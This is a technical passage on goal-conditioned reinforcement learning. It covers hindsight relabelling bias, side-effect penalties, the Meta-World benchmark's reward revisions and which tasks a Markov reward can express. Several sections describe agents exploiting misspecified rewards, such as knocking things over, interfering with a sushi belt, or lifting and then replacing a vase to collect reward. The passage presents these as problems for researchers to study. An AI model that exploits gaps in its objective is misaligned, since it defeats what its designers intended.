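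Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, derive the size of the distortion. Among transitions relabelled with goal g′, the probability of the next state s′ is its true probability multiplied by

P(g′ | s′) / P(g′ | s, a)

The numerator is the probability that the episode will supply g′ as a substitute goal, given that the agent has reached s′. The denominator is the same probability before the result of the action is known. For a throw that lands in bin 3, the fraction is 1 / 0.1 = 10, so relabelling makes a one-in-ten result look certain. Keeping the original goals in the buffer weakens this effect, which is why the robot's estimate was 0.82 and not 1.

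The bias disappears in a *deterministic* environment, where an action in a given state always has the same result. There, s and a determine s′, so the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and its value is 1. Blier and Ollivier use this idea to prove that relabelled Q-learning has the correct action values as its solution if the environment is deterministic, every state can be reached from every other, and the agent sometimes tries every action. Relabelling then affects how often the agent updates each value, but not the number it updates towards. Simulated robot arms are usually deterministic, which helps to explain why the method did so well on them.

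Blier and Ollivier also propose a method for random environments. After each step, it raises the value for the goal the agent has just reached. It separately updates the value for a goal drawn independently of the result, so lucky results get no extra weight. The method learned in the environment with the freezing action, where relabelling failed. But its estimates vary a lot from sample to sample, and it learned nothing on the simulated pushing task, which relabelling solves easily.

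USHER keeps relabelling but gives over-represented results less weight, using a network that learns how likely each goal is to become a substitute. Relabelled data contains no throws that had bin 3 as their goal and missed, and weighting can't restore absent results, so Schramm and colleagues also mix in some goals drawn at random.

In a simulation with a traffic light, a car trained with ordinary relabelling ran the red light, while one trained with USHER waited. A simulated ball-throwing robot, with a 50% chance of wind, hit its target 75% of the time with USHER and 55% without. On a physical wheeled robot whose short route was sometimes blocked, USHER reached 6 goals out of 10 and ordinary relabelling reached 4, too small a difference to mean much by itself. USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update. Its guarantee assumes that nothing relevant is hidden from the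 agent. USHER still did better in the ball-throwing task, which broke this assumption because the wind was set at the start of each episode.

### Copying successes

Some methods use relabelled data without learning action values. They label each episode with what it achieved and train the policy to copy the actions. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues prove that this can make a policy worse.

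Suppose a robot throws objects into two bins, and each throw lands in the bin it aimed at two times out of three. If the robot always aims at the requested bin, it succeeds 67% of the time. If it gets equal numbers of requests for each bin, a third of the throws that land in the left bin were aimed at the right one. A policy that copies those throws when asked for the left bin will aim right a third of the time, and its success rate will fall to 56%. In Eysenbach and colleagues' two-task example, the loss is 13%. They trace the problem to mixing actions that the agent took for different tasks, and neither more data nor a larger network removes it.

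### Learning about every goal

Hindsight bias arises because the method picks the substitute goal after seeing the result. An agent that uses every transition for every goal doesn't make that choice. In the example with ten bins, all 1,000 throws would count towards the estimate for bin 3, and about 100 would be successes, giving the correct estimate of about 0.1.

Matthews and colleagues built a network in 2026 that updates its values this way for 512 goals at once. Training was only 34% slower than learning about one goal at a time. In most episodes of their game, the agent did not reach its assigned goal, so an ordinary learner learned little from them. Hindsight relabelling improved that learner's results only slightly.

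The extra updates helped the agent learn to mine coal, for example. An ordinary goal-conditioned network never learned to collect coal on request. The all-goals network learned a rough method from episodes in which the agent had picked up coal while doing something else. When Matthews and colleagues trained the two networks side by side and let both influence the agent's actions, the rough method produced some successes on request, and the ordinary network learned from those successes to collect coal well.

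The network has a fixed list of goals, but positions in a maze are continuous. Matthews and colleagues therefore laid a grid over the maze and replaced each target with the nearest grid point. With this change, the method beat the others at controlling a simulated four-legged robot in a small maze and roughly matched the best of them in a larger one. A grid would not work for goals with many dimensions, because the number of points grows too fast with each added dimension.

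### What a target position leaves out

For the robot arm, as for Schaul and colleagues' grid worlds, the reward is right for the stated goal by construction, but it is less clear whether the goal identifies the intended task. The goal consists of three coordinates for the object, so it doesn't limit the force the arm uses, the path it takes or the damage it does, and it doesn't specify which way up the object should be. In the pushing task, the trained arm moved the box by a mixture of pushing and rolling, which would spill a cup of coffee. The tolerance is also generous, since the box was 5 centimetres wide and could miss the target by more than its own width and still count as a success.

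Relabelling cannot add requirements that the goal leaves out. If the arm knocks over a glass on the way, the relabelled episode still counts as a full success at moving the box to where it stopped.

One remedy is to include more in the goal. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pinto and Abbeel, 2020) describes each task by a list of numbers that can include a target, the position of an obstacle to avoid and a penalty for using energy. The final state is then not enough to determine a substitute goal, because it doesn't show how much energy use should matter. Li and colleagues instead look for the task that an episode serves best.

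The method samples candidate tasks at random and calculates the return the episode would have earned on each. It then compares each return with what earlier episodes would have earned on the same task, and relabels the episode with the task on which it ranks highest. It uses rank rather than raw return because some tasks give high rewards for almost any behaviour. If an episode earns 12 on task A, where most earlier episodes earned 15, and 3 on task B, where most earned 1, it is a better example of B.

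In one test, a point had to reach a target while avoiding an obstacle, and it took a curved path. Hindsight experience replay moved the target to the end of the path and left the obstacle where it was. Li and colleagues' method also moved the obstacle to a spot inside the curve, so that the detour made sense. On five simulated problems, their method produced better policies than the alternatives, in some cases with as little as a fifth of the experience. But the designer still has to think of energy and obstacles in advance and write a reward for each.

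### Keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, try to spare the designer from listing everything that the agent should leave alone. They argue that side effects matter because someone may want the agent to do another task in the same place afterwards. A robot that breaks a vase can no longer put flowers in it. So they add a second reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable:

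extra reward = β × D × the average over future goals i of E[γ^Nᵢ]

Nᵢ is the number of steps the agent would need to reach goal i from its current state, and β sets how much future tasks count. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. Every possible state is a future goal, and all are equally likely.

Suppose there are only four future goals, each two steps away. With γ = 0.9, each contributes 0.81, so the average is 0.81. If the robot breaks a vase that two of the goals require, those two contribute 0 and the average falls to 0.405. If β is large enough, the robot does better to walk round the vase.

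An older idea was to reward the agent for being able to return to its starting state. This is the special case with a single future goal, and it fails when the task requires something irreversible. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs. Once they are broken, it has lost all of this reward, which then gives it no reason to avoid further irreversible damage, such as setting fire to the kitchen.

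The future-task reward also has a fault, which is that it can encourage the agent to interfere with events around it. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person who will eat it. Some future goals involve the sushi, so the agent takes it off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by comparing the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing since the start. The agent gets credit for a future goal only to the extent that the imaginary agent could also reach it. Since the person would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing, the agent earns nothing by saving it.

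They tested the rewards in five small grid worlds and counted unwanted effects per episode. In the last three, the agent has to get past boxes without pushing them into places from which it can't move them back:

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | One box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
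| Future tasks, compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| The same, estimated by a network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact calculation avoided every side effect but needed too much memory for the largest world. Estimating the distances with a universal value function made that world manageable but failed to prevent about a third of the side effects there. Without better estimates, this method can't be expected to be more reliable in a real kitchen.

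The comparison with doing nothing is also hard to apply to machines that have no action amounting to doing nothing, and Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of a default to others. Their proof that the agent will not interfere covers only deterministic environments. If a visitor walks in and knocks over a vase one time in ten, the agent should leave the visitor alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase itself in the rest. To do this, it would have to know which case it was in, which is hard to arrange outside a simulation.

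The starting point of the comparison matters too. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. If the robot had done nothing from the start, the vase would have survived, so the robot has a reason to close the door behind it. If the comparison began only after the door was open, the vase would already count as lost and the robot would have no such reason. But comparing from the start can encourage a robot to undo its own work. A robot rewarded for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have fallen if the robot had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding every state in which the vase is intact, instead of the act of lifting it, which returns part of the work to the designer.

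Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, object that this approach protects only the agent's own future abilities. A robot that kept every tool where only it could reach would lose little under the future-task reward, even though nobody else could work. They propose rewarding the agent for the returns others can expect from the state it leaves behind, multiplied by a "caring coefficient" that sets how much others count. A robot with a high coefficient would return a shared tool after using it.

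Adding up other people's returns lets a large benefit to one person outweigh harm to another, so Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also offer versions that are based on the return of whoever is worst off or that give no credit for improvements. All the versions that protect people's future prospects require the designer to supply a probability distribution over what those people value.

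## Fifty hand-written rewards: the Meta-World benchmark

The hindsight experiments used one success test for every goal, because every goal was a position for an object. A robot that also has to open drawers, close doors and fit parts together needs a different test for each kind of task, and probably a different shaped reward too. Meta-World, a benchmark first released in 2019, has 50 such tasks for one simulated robot arm, each with a handwritten shaped reward. Its designers later replaced all the rewards without clearly documenting the change, and researchers continued to compare scores obtained under the old rewards with scores obtained under the new ones. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) trained the same methods under both sets of rewards to measure the effect of the change.

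### One arm and a task label

Some tasks, such as closing a door, need only a push. Others, such as picking up an object and placing it at a target, need a grasp, and some, such as opening a drawer, need both. In every task, an action is four numbers, three that move the hand and one that sets the gripper's fingers. An observation is 39 numbers, which cover the hand, the gripper, the positions and orientations of up to two objects, the same readings from the previous step, and the coordinates of the target.

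The agent also receives a label, which is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the current task's position. The goal g therefore consists of the label, which identifies the kind of task, and the coordinates, which identify where to do it.

Researchers use the benchmark in two ways. In MT10 and MT50, an agent trains on 10 or 50 tasks and is tested on the same ones. In ML10 and ML45, it trains on 10 or 45 tasks and then has a few episodes to adapt to each of five new ones. ML10 and ML45 also set the target coordinates to zero, so the agent has to find the target by trial and error, like the delivery robot with the hidden goal. The score is always the average success rate, which doesn't depend on the size of the rewards used in training.

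### One reward edited into fifty

The first set of rewards, V1, began as a single reward for pick-and-place. According to the Farama Foundation's *Reward Functions*, a page of the benchmark's documentation, the starting point was the version of that task with a wall in the way. The reward led the arm through six steps:

1. Move the open gripper above the object.
2. Lower it.
3. Close it on the object, and remember that this has happened.
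4. Rise high enough to clear any wall.
5. Move above the target.
6. Lower the object to the target.

The designers adapted the reward to other tasks by removing the steps those tasks did not need. Reaching only requires the hand to arrive at a target, so they dropped the terms for approaching and gripping an object and kept one for approaching the target.

A simplified version shows why those terms had to be removed. Suppose an object lies 40 centimetres from the target, and the reward for reaching is minus the distance from hand to target. The reward is then highest, at 0, when the hand is at the target. If the designer forgets to delete the approach term, which is minus the distance from hand to object, the total is 0 − 40 = −40 at the target, −40 − 0 = −40 at the object, and −20 − 20 = −40 halfway between them. The total is the same anywhere on the line between the two, so the reward doesn't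 favour finishing the task. Any extra reward for gripping the object would make staying at the object the best option.

In pick-and-place, the same term is very useful. If the reward were only minus the distance from object to target, it would stay at −40 wherever the hand went, until the arm happened to move the object. The approach term gives the arm feedback before then. It stops interfering once the arm grips the object, because the hand and object then move together and the distance between them stays near zero.

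The fourth step helps when there is a wall, but on an empty table it would reward the arm for taking a detour. The third step makes the reward depend on whether the gripper closed on the object earlier in the episode, which breaks the rule that a reward should depend only on the current step. The next section discusses the limits of that rule.

Editing worked reasonably well for some tasks. McLean and colleagues report that for others, optimising the V1 reward would never have produced a high success rate. Those rewards were misspecified because an agent could score highly on them and still fail the task.

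### The second set

The second set, V2, has mostly separate rewards for the 50 tasks and was designed with four aims. A standard learning algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), should be able to learn each task from its reward within 20 million steps. The reward should not force any movement that success doesn't require, such as rising as if to clear a wall in a task that has no wall. Rewards should be similar in size across tasks. Each reward should depend only on the current step.

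They built the rewards from "fuzzy" constraints. An ordinary constraint, such as "the object is in the gripper", is either true or false. A fuzzy one gives a number above 0 and up to 1, where 1 means satisfied, and the number rises as the arm gets closer to satisfying it. To require two constraints at once, with values x and y, the designers used the Hamacher product:

xy / (x + y − xy)

If both constraints are half satisfied, the result is 0.25 / 0.75, or about 0.33. If the first is fully satisfied, the result is y, so the reward depends only on what remains to be done. For alternatives, the designers used a weighted sum. They then multiplied the result by 10, after finding that PPO learned significantly better this way than with a maximum reward of 1 per step.

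Designers could make a task easier to learn by adding constraints to its reward, but each constraint risked prescribing how the arm should move. With the final rewards, PPO reached a success rate of roughly 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. These rewards contain a lot of information about key moments, such as whether the gripper holds the object, but very little about avoiding obstacles.

### Scores that could not be compared

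The V1 reward for pick-and-place starts slightly below zero and peaks at around 1,200 per step, while the V2 reward starts at zero and peaks at 10. Both sets of rewards were called Meta-World, so a researcher could copy a score from an earlier paper without realising that that paper's agent had learned from different rewards.

McLean and colleagues reimplemented several published methods and trained each with 10 random seeds. They tested every agent on 50 episodes per task, one for each target location, and compared *interquartile means*, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. Three of the methods are neural networks designed to control what tasks share. Soft Modularization learns which parts of the network each task should use. PaCo combines a shared set of parameters with a separate set for each task. MOORE keeps its shared representations as different as possible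 and combines them according to the task. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Method | MT10, V1 | MT10, V2 | MT10, published | MT50, V1 | MT50, V2 | MT50, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.4 | 84.9 | 71.8 | 60.6 | 65.8 | 61.0 |
| PaCo | 26.2 | 73.6 | 85.4 | 18.6 | 58.4 | 57.3 |
| MOORE | 61.4 | 83.2 | 88.7 | 61.2 | 65.3 | 72.9 |

Soft Modularization's published MT10 score came from training on the V1 reward, and MOORE's, which was 17 points higher, came from V2. When both methods trained on V2, Soft Modularization was ahead by 1.7 points. Most of MOORE's apparent advantage therefore came from V2's easier reward.

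Some of the other comparisons are less certain because the paper reports three of the figures inconsistently. The table above follows its main comparison, which takes the published scores from the paper that introduced MOORE. In a second table, PaCo's published MT10 score is 71.6, which would mean the re-run under V2 reproduced it closely. MOORE's MT50 score under V2 is 72.0 in that table, which would put it ahead of Soft Modularization there. PaCo's MT50 score under V2 also differs between the tables, but only by half a point. None of these discrepancies affects PaCo's fall on MT10 from 73.6 to 26.2 when only the reward changed. Part of that fall may be due to tuning, because McLean and colleagues took each method's settings from its original paper, and PaCo's came from work with V2.

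All the multi-task methods did better under V2 than under V1. Among the methods that adapt to new tasks, MAML did about equally well with either set of rewards. RL² did much worse with V1, probably because its input includes past rewards and V1's rewards are so large.

McLean and colleagues kept both sets of rewards rather than writing a third, and added an explicit option to choose between them. They also ask researchers to state which version they used and to run competing methods themselves. This takes a lot of computing time, since one training run on their hardware took about 25 hours for MT50 and six for MT10.

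### How one task can dominate a shared network

McLean and colleagues think V2 was easier mainly because its rewards have similar sizes across tasks. Reward size matters because training usually reduces the squared difference between the value network's estimate and a target value, so an error of 100 counts 10,000 times as much as an error of 1.

Suppose a network serves two tasks, A and B, and contains a number w that is added to the estimated value of closing the gripper in both. It starts at 0. In task A, closing the gripper is really worth 1,000 and the network estimates 900. In task B, it is really worth 10 and the network estimates 11. Both estimates are off by 10%. Training on the two tasks together looks for the w that minimises

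(100 − w)² + (−1 − w)²

The answer is 49.5, which raises the estimate for task A to 949.5, now only 5% too low, and the estimate for task B to 60.5, about six times the correct value. If keeping the gripper open is worth 12 in task B, this training switches the arm from the correct choice to the wrong one.

Dividing all of task A's rewards by 100 solves the problem. Closing the gripper in task A is then worth 10 and the estimate is 9, so the correct w is 1 for task A and −1 for task B. The best compromise is 0, which leaves both estimates off by 10%, but the arm still makes the right choice in task B.

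A real network has millions of parameters and receives the task label, so it can separate the tasks to some extent, but it learns to do so from the same lopsided errors. The size of a task's rewards therefore has much the same effect as the probability p(g) in the corridor. If training stops a little short of the optimum, the network will probably do worse on the task with small rewards.

The evidence from Meta-World is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. McLean and colleagues found that a standard multi-task agent had a much lower value error under V2. But squared errors shrink when rewards shrink, even if the estimates are no more accurate relative to the rewards. Lowering the peak reward from 1,200 to 10 would by itself reduce squared errors by a factor of 14,400. The higher success rates under V2 are better evidence, but V1 and V2 also differ in which movements they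 reward and whether they depend on the past. Isolating the effect of scale would require rescaling the V1 rewards and changing nothing else.

### Conflicting gradients

Two tasks can interfere even when their rewards are the same size. Training changes a network's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. This direction comes from the *gradient*, a list of how sensitive the error is to each parameter. Two tasks' gradients conflict when the best direction for one task increases the error on the other.

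In a network with only two adjustable numbers, the best change for task A might be (4, 0), meaning the first number should rise by 4 and the second should stay the same. The best change for task B might be (−1, 1). The *dot product* of these changes, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results, is 4 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −4. A negative dot product means the changes conflict.

An ordinary learner adds the two changes and moves by (3, 1). The dot product of (3, 1) with task B's own change is −2, so task B gets worse. PCGrad, a method from 2020, first removes from each change the part that works against the other. For two conflicting changes a and b, it replaces a with

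a − (a·b / b·b) b

where the dot stands for the dot product. Task A's change becomes (4, 0) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (2, 2), and task B's becomes (0, 1) by the same rule. Their sum is (2, 3). Its dot product is 8 with task A's original change and 1 with task B's, so a small step in this direction improves both tasks. Task A pays for this with slower progress, since the ordinary sum would have given it 12.

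PCGrad and Soft Modularization were the two best methods in the re-runs on MT10. But McLean and colleagues could not reproduce PCGrad's published scores. Its success rate was 70.5% on MT10, compared with the published 90%, and 45.8% on MT50, compared with 70%. They suspect the original experiments used an early version of Meta-World that is no longer available.

### A wrong reward or a hard optimisation problem

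Unequal reward scales and conflicting gradients can ruin training even when every reward is correct. Rescaling rewards or projecting gradients can help with these problems. Multiplying all of a task's rewards by 100 does not change which policy is best for that task, but leaving the approach term in the reaching reward does. When the reward is wrong in this way, a better optimiser only makes the arm better at collecting it.

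One way to tell them apart is to train a separate network on the task alone. If it succeeds where the shared network failed, the reward is probably adequate and sharing probably caused the failure. If it earns a high reward without completing the task, the reward is misspecified. If it fails and earns little reward, the task may be hard to explore or learn. V2's first aim amounts to running this check on all 50 tasks. Most of its rewards pass, but the few tasks on which PPO did not reach 90% could have any of these problems.

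The success rate on MT10 and MT50 is less informative about whether an agent uses its goal as intended. An agent could recognise some tasks by the objects in front of it and ignore the label, much as the delivery robot followed the colour of its parcel. This would not lower its success rate, because the test tasks are the same as the training tasks.

### Many rewards for one task

Meta-World gives each task one reward at a time, although V1 and V2 show that designers can write very different rewards for the same task. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) train one agent on many rewards at once. Their method applies to rewards made of several measurable components, such as a running robot's speed and effort.

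The agent always acts to maximise one main reward. After each step, it stores the reward's components separately in its replay buffer. During training, it uses the main reward for about half of the stored steps. For the rest, it draws an alternative reward at random and recomputes the total. The policy and the value network both receive a code for the reward in use. This resembles hindsight relabelling, but it replaces the reward's weights instead of the goal.

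For example, suppose the main reward is speed − 0.1 × effort. A step with a speed of 2 and an effort of 5 earns 1.5. An alternative reward might halve the weight on speed and quadruple the weight on effort, so the same step would earn 0.5 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −1. The agent learns from this one step that the action was good under the first reward and bad under the second.

Nauman and colleagues obtain the alternatives either by multiplying each weight by a random factor between 0.25 and 4 or by using the rewards of related tasks. In the second case, an agent learning to run also learns what reward its steps would have earned for standing or walking. They tested the method on simulated animals and humanoids, not on Meta-World.

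Training on the alternative rewards improved performance on the main reward. Across 23 tasks, rewards with randomly changed weights raised the final score of a strong learning algorithm by around 10%. On four tasks with a simulated dog, borrowed rewards let a multi-task agent learn with less than half the experience. The agent needed a code identifying the reward in use, and results got worse when Nauman and colleagues withheld it. The form of the code made little difference. A network with 2.5 million parameters benefited from the extra rewards, but one with 0.3 million did not.

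For the algorithms that normalise rewards, Nauman and colleagues tracked the size of each reward separately so that large ones would not dominate. Their results on conflicting gradients are harder to reconcile with the reasoning behind PCGrad. They removed one borrowed reward at a time from eight humanoid tasks and measured the effect on the main task. A reward helped by 2% on average, with a range from −5% to 10%. Rewards whose gradients conflicted more often with the main one tended to help more, with a correlation of 0.51. Over training, conflict with the borrowed rewards occurred in 7% of comparisons for agents that had learned from them, against 51% for agents that had not.

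Perhaps a conflicting reward contains information that the main reward lacks, and a large enough network can learn to accommodate both. If so, removing the conflict might remove some of the benefit. But the evidence is only a correlation over 48 pairs of rewards from eight tasks, and Nauman and colleagues did not compare their method with PCGrad.

Changing the code can also change a trained agent's behaviour. In tests with different running speeds, standing heights and penalties for effort, the agent averaged 0.58 on the alternative rewards, compared with 0.26 for an agent trained on the main reward alone. A designer who finds that a robot moves too violently could therefore raise the weight on effort without retraining the robot. This works less well the further the new reward is from the main one, because the agent has only acted to maximise the main one and may have no experience of the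 states the new reward favours.

The designer still chooses the weights, but now does so through the agent's input. Most of the experiments score agents on the main reward, so they measure how well an agent learns that reward, not whether it was the right one. Changing the weights also cannot add a missing term, since multiplying a weight of zero by 4 still gives zero. In the 23-task experiment, the agent drew its alternatives from a fixed set of 1,024. If the main reward has no term for damage to the surroundings, none of the 1,024 will have one.

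## Tasks that no reward on the current step can express

A designer can add a missing term for damage to a reward, but for some tasks every reward that depends only on the current step fails, whatever terms it includes. Such a reward, called a *Markov reward*, can depend on the state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a Markov reward can express. They were examining the *reward hypothesis*, Richard Sutton's 2004 proposal that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received step by step.

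### What counts as expressing a task

To examine the hypothesis, Abel and colleagues needed a definition of "task" that does not mention reward. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who will maximise any reward she gives him. Alice can describe her task in three ways. She can divide all deterministic policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, or rank policies, perhaps leaving some pairs unranked. She can also rank *trajectories*, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. A ranking of trajectories can depend on how Bob reaches a goal, such as how long he takes.

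A reward *realises* a set of acceptable policies if they all have the same value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one. Under a looser definition, the acceptable policies can differ in value, as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. A reward realises a ranking of policies if their values from the starting state follow the ranking, and a ranking of trajectories if their discounted returns do.

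### Two states, two buttons

Abel and colleagues' main counterexample has two states, A and B. Suppose the agent presses button 1 or button 2 at each step and moves to the other state either way. The task is to use a different button in each state. If "12" denotes the policy that presses 1 in A and 2 in B, the acceptable policies are 12 and 21, and the unacceptable ones are 11 and 22.

If the agent starts in A and γ is 0.9, its discounted visits to A add up to 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + …, or about 5.26, and its visits to B to about 4.74. The buttons don't affect where it goes, so these totals are the same for every policy. Let a₁ be the reward for pressing 1 in A, b₂ the reward for pressing 2 in B, and so on. Then

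V(12) = 5.26 a₁ + 4.74 b₂

V(21) = 5.26 a₂ + 4.74 b₁

V(11) = 5.26 a₁ + 4.74 b₁

V(22) = 5.26 a₂ + 4.74 b₂

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so V(12) + V(21) = V(11) + V(22). If 12 and 21 are both optimal with value V, the other two values sum to 2V. Neither can be more than V, so both equal V, and the unacceptable policies are optimal as well. The looser version fails too, because if both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, the two sums could not be equal. Abel and colleagues show that changing γ or the way the agent moves between the states does not help.

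The other counterexample is a task that requires a particular action in a state the agent never visits. Two policies that differ only in that state have the same value under any reward. This matters less in practice, since the two policies also behave identically.

Abel and colleagues then drew random sets of acceptable policies in small random environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, there were sets that no Markov reward could express. The share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. But people don't choose tasks at random, so a designer can't infer from these shares how often the problem will come up.

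### Always moving in the same direction

A more natural example is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction but may choose which of the four. The state is its position. The acceptable policies are "always left", "always right", "always up" and "always down". Abel and colleagues state that no Markov reward can make these four better than every other policy.

This is easiest to prove if an episode can start in any cell. Suppose all four policies are optimal on average over the starting cells. Each must then be optimal from every cell, because a Markov decision process always has a policy that is best from every state at once. So all four moves are optimal in every cell, and a robot that zigzags across the grid does as well as one that goes straight. The result is weaker if every episode starts in the same cell. A reward for moving outwards along the four straight lines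 from that cell could then make the four policies optimal, and they would tie only with policies that differ from them in cells the robot never enters.

Now let a goal g name the direction, and set

r(s, a, g) = 1 if a = g, and 0 otherwise

Abel and colleagues do not take this step, which makes the goal part of the state as in the corridor, but its effect follows from their definitions. With γ = 0.9, a robot that always moves in direction g earns a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. No step can give a reward above 1, so a single wrong move lowers the return and later steps cannot make up the loss. For each g, the policy of always moving in direction g therefore has a higher return than every policy that moves differently in any cell the robot reaches. Policies that differ only in unreached cells have the same return, but there are no such cells if episodes can start anywhere.

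However, a customer, the designer or a random draw must now choose the direction before the episode begins, whereas the original task left that choice to the robot. A robot told to go up earns nothing for going steadily right, which the original task allowed. The goal-conditioned reward therefore expresses four narrower tasks rather than the original one.

### A test for expressibility

For a known environment, Abel and colleagues can check whether any Markov reward expresses a task. A policy's value is a sum over states and actions, in which each reward is multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. The environment and the policy fix these counts, so the value is a linear function of the unknown rewards. The check can therefore use *linear programming*, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. For a set of acceptable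 policies, it works as follows:

1. List the *fringe*, meaning every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. Compute the counts for the acceptable policies and the fringe.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value, V.
4. Require every fringe policy to have a value of at most V − ε.
5. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible.

If ε can be positive, the resulting rewards express the task; otherwise, no Markov reward does. In the two-state example, 11 and 22 are both in the fringe, so their values sum to at most 2V − 2ε. But they must sum to 2V, so ε cannot be positive.

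Checking only the fringe greatly reduces the number of policies to compare. With ten cells and four moves there are 1,048,576 deterministic policies, but a single acceptable policy has only 30 neighbours. Checking the neighbours is enough because changing one state's action at a time can turn any policy into an optimal one without ever lowering its value. A route from an acceptable policy to an unacceptable optimum would have to pass through the fringe, where the value drops, so the optimum must be acceptable. Every route from an unacceptable policy to the optimum therefore passes through the fringe, so the starting policy is worth no more than some fringe policy.

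The same program can design a reward. Abel and colleagues tried this in a small grid with a goal cell and a fire cell, where 35% of moves slip sideways. They listed two very cautious policies as acceptable, and Q-learning with the designed reward quickly found one of them. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, Q-learning was slower and settled on slightly different behaviour.

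To use the test, the designer has to know how the environment responds to every action and which policies are acceptable. A designer who knew that much might not need reinforcement learning. The rewards must also be free to take any value. If they are limited to a fixed list, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case.

### One reward for several environments

A designer can also look for one reward that works in several environments by putting the constraints for all of them into the same program. But Abel and colleagues prove that such a reward may not exist, even if the task is expressible in each environment separately.

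Their example amounts to a robot that starts at random in the left or right room of a building and should press button 1 in the left room and button 2 in the right. In the first building, button 1 keeps the robot where it is and button 2 moves it to the other room, so a robot that does the task ends up on the left. In the second building, the buttons' effects are swapped, so the same behaviour takes it to the right. If the reward depends only on the room, it must be higher for the left room in the first building and for the right room in the second.

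This example relies on the reward ignoring the action, since a reward of 1 for each correct press would work in both buildings. Abel and colleagues suspected that similar cases exist for richer rewards, and ranking policies produces one for rewards on state and action. Suppose the buttons no longer move the robot. The designer ranks pressing 1 in both rooms first, pressing it in exactly one room second (no matter which), and never pressing it last. For the two second-ranked policies to tie, the bonus for pressing 1 must be larger in the room where the robot spends less time. If the robot divides its discounted time equally in one building, the bonuses there must be equal. If it spends a tenth of its time on the left in the other, the left bonus must be nine times the right one, so no single pair of bonuses fits both buildings.

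A goal-conditioned agent that works in many buildings has the same difficulty if its reward does not depend on the building. Including the building in the goal lets the designer write a separate reward for each one, but then someone has to identify the building correctly. The designer also won't have written a reward for a building they didn't anticipate.

### When the reward hypothesis holds

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what the hypothesis requires. They object to defining goals by policies, because this leaves an intelligent agent with little to do except carry out the policy. They start instead from preferences between *histories*, which are complete records of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. They prove that a Markov reward can express these preferences if and only if the preferences meet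 five conditions. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

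Bowling and colleagues call the fifth condition *temporal γ-indifference*. When the same step t is added before two possible futures, the strength of the preference between them is multiplied by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 that may vary from step to step. The utility u of a history then has the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Since γ(t) is never negative, an earlier step can weaken or remove a preference about the future, but cannot reverse it. The two-button task requires such a reversal, because the agent should prefer 2 in B after pressing 1 in A, but prefer 1 in B after pressing 2 in A. The task with the unvisited state cannot be expressed because its two policies produce identical histories, so neither can be preferred on the basis of its histories.

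### Adding memory

If preferences meet only the first four conditions, a reward still exists, but it may have to depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is then how much that step raises the utility of the history so far. Using the whole history is rarely practical, since a robot with four moves can make about 10⁶⁰ different sequences of 100 moves.

Many tasks need far less memory. According to Bowling and colleagues, *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) resolved the two-button example with a simple way of constructing a new state. The state needs only one extra bit to record the last button pressed. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for pressing the other button, so policies 12 and 21 earn more than 11 and 22. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that should bring coffee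 only if someone asked for it earlier and has not had it yet. The paper's algorithms learn what to remember by comparing records of rewarded episodes with records of unrewarded ones.

When the designer knows what the agent must remember, a *reward machine* can store it. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a finite set of machine states, each with its own reward function, and rules for moving between them when certain events occur. A separate *labelling function* detects the events. In the paper's office example, a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a "no coffee" state and moves to a "has coffee" state when the robot picks some up. Reaching the office gives a reward of 1 only in the second state. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode without a reward. The reward depends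 on the past if the state is only the robot's position, and adding the machine's state makes it Markov.

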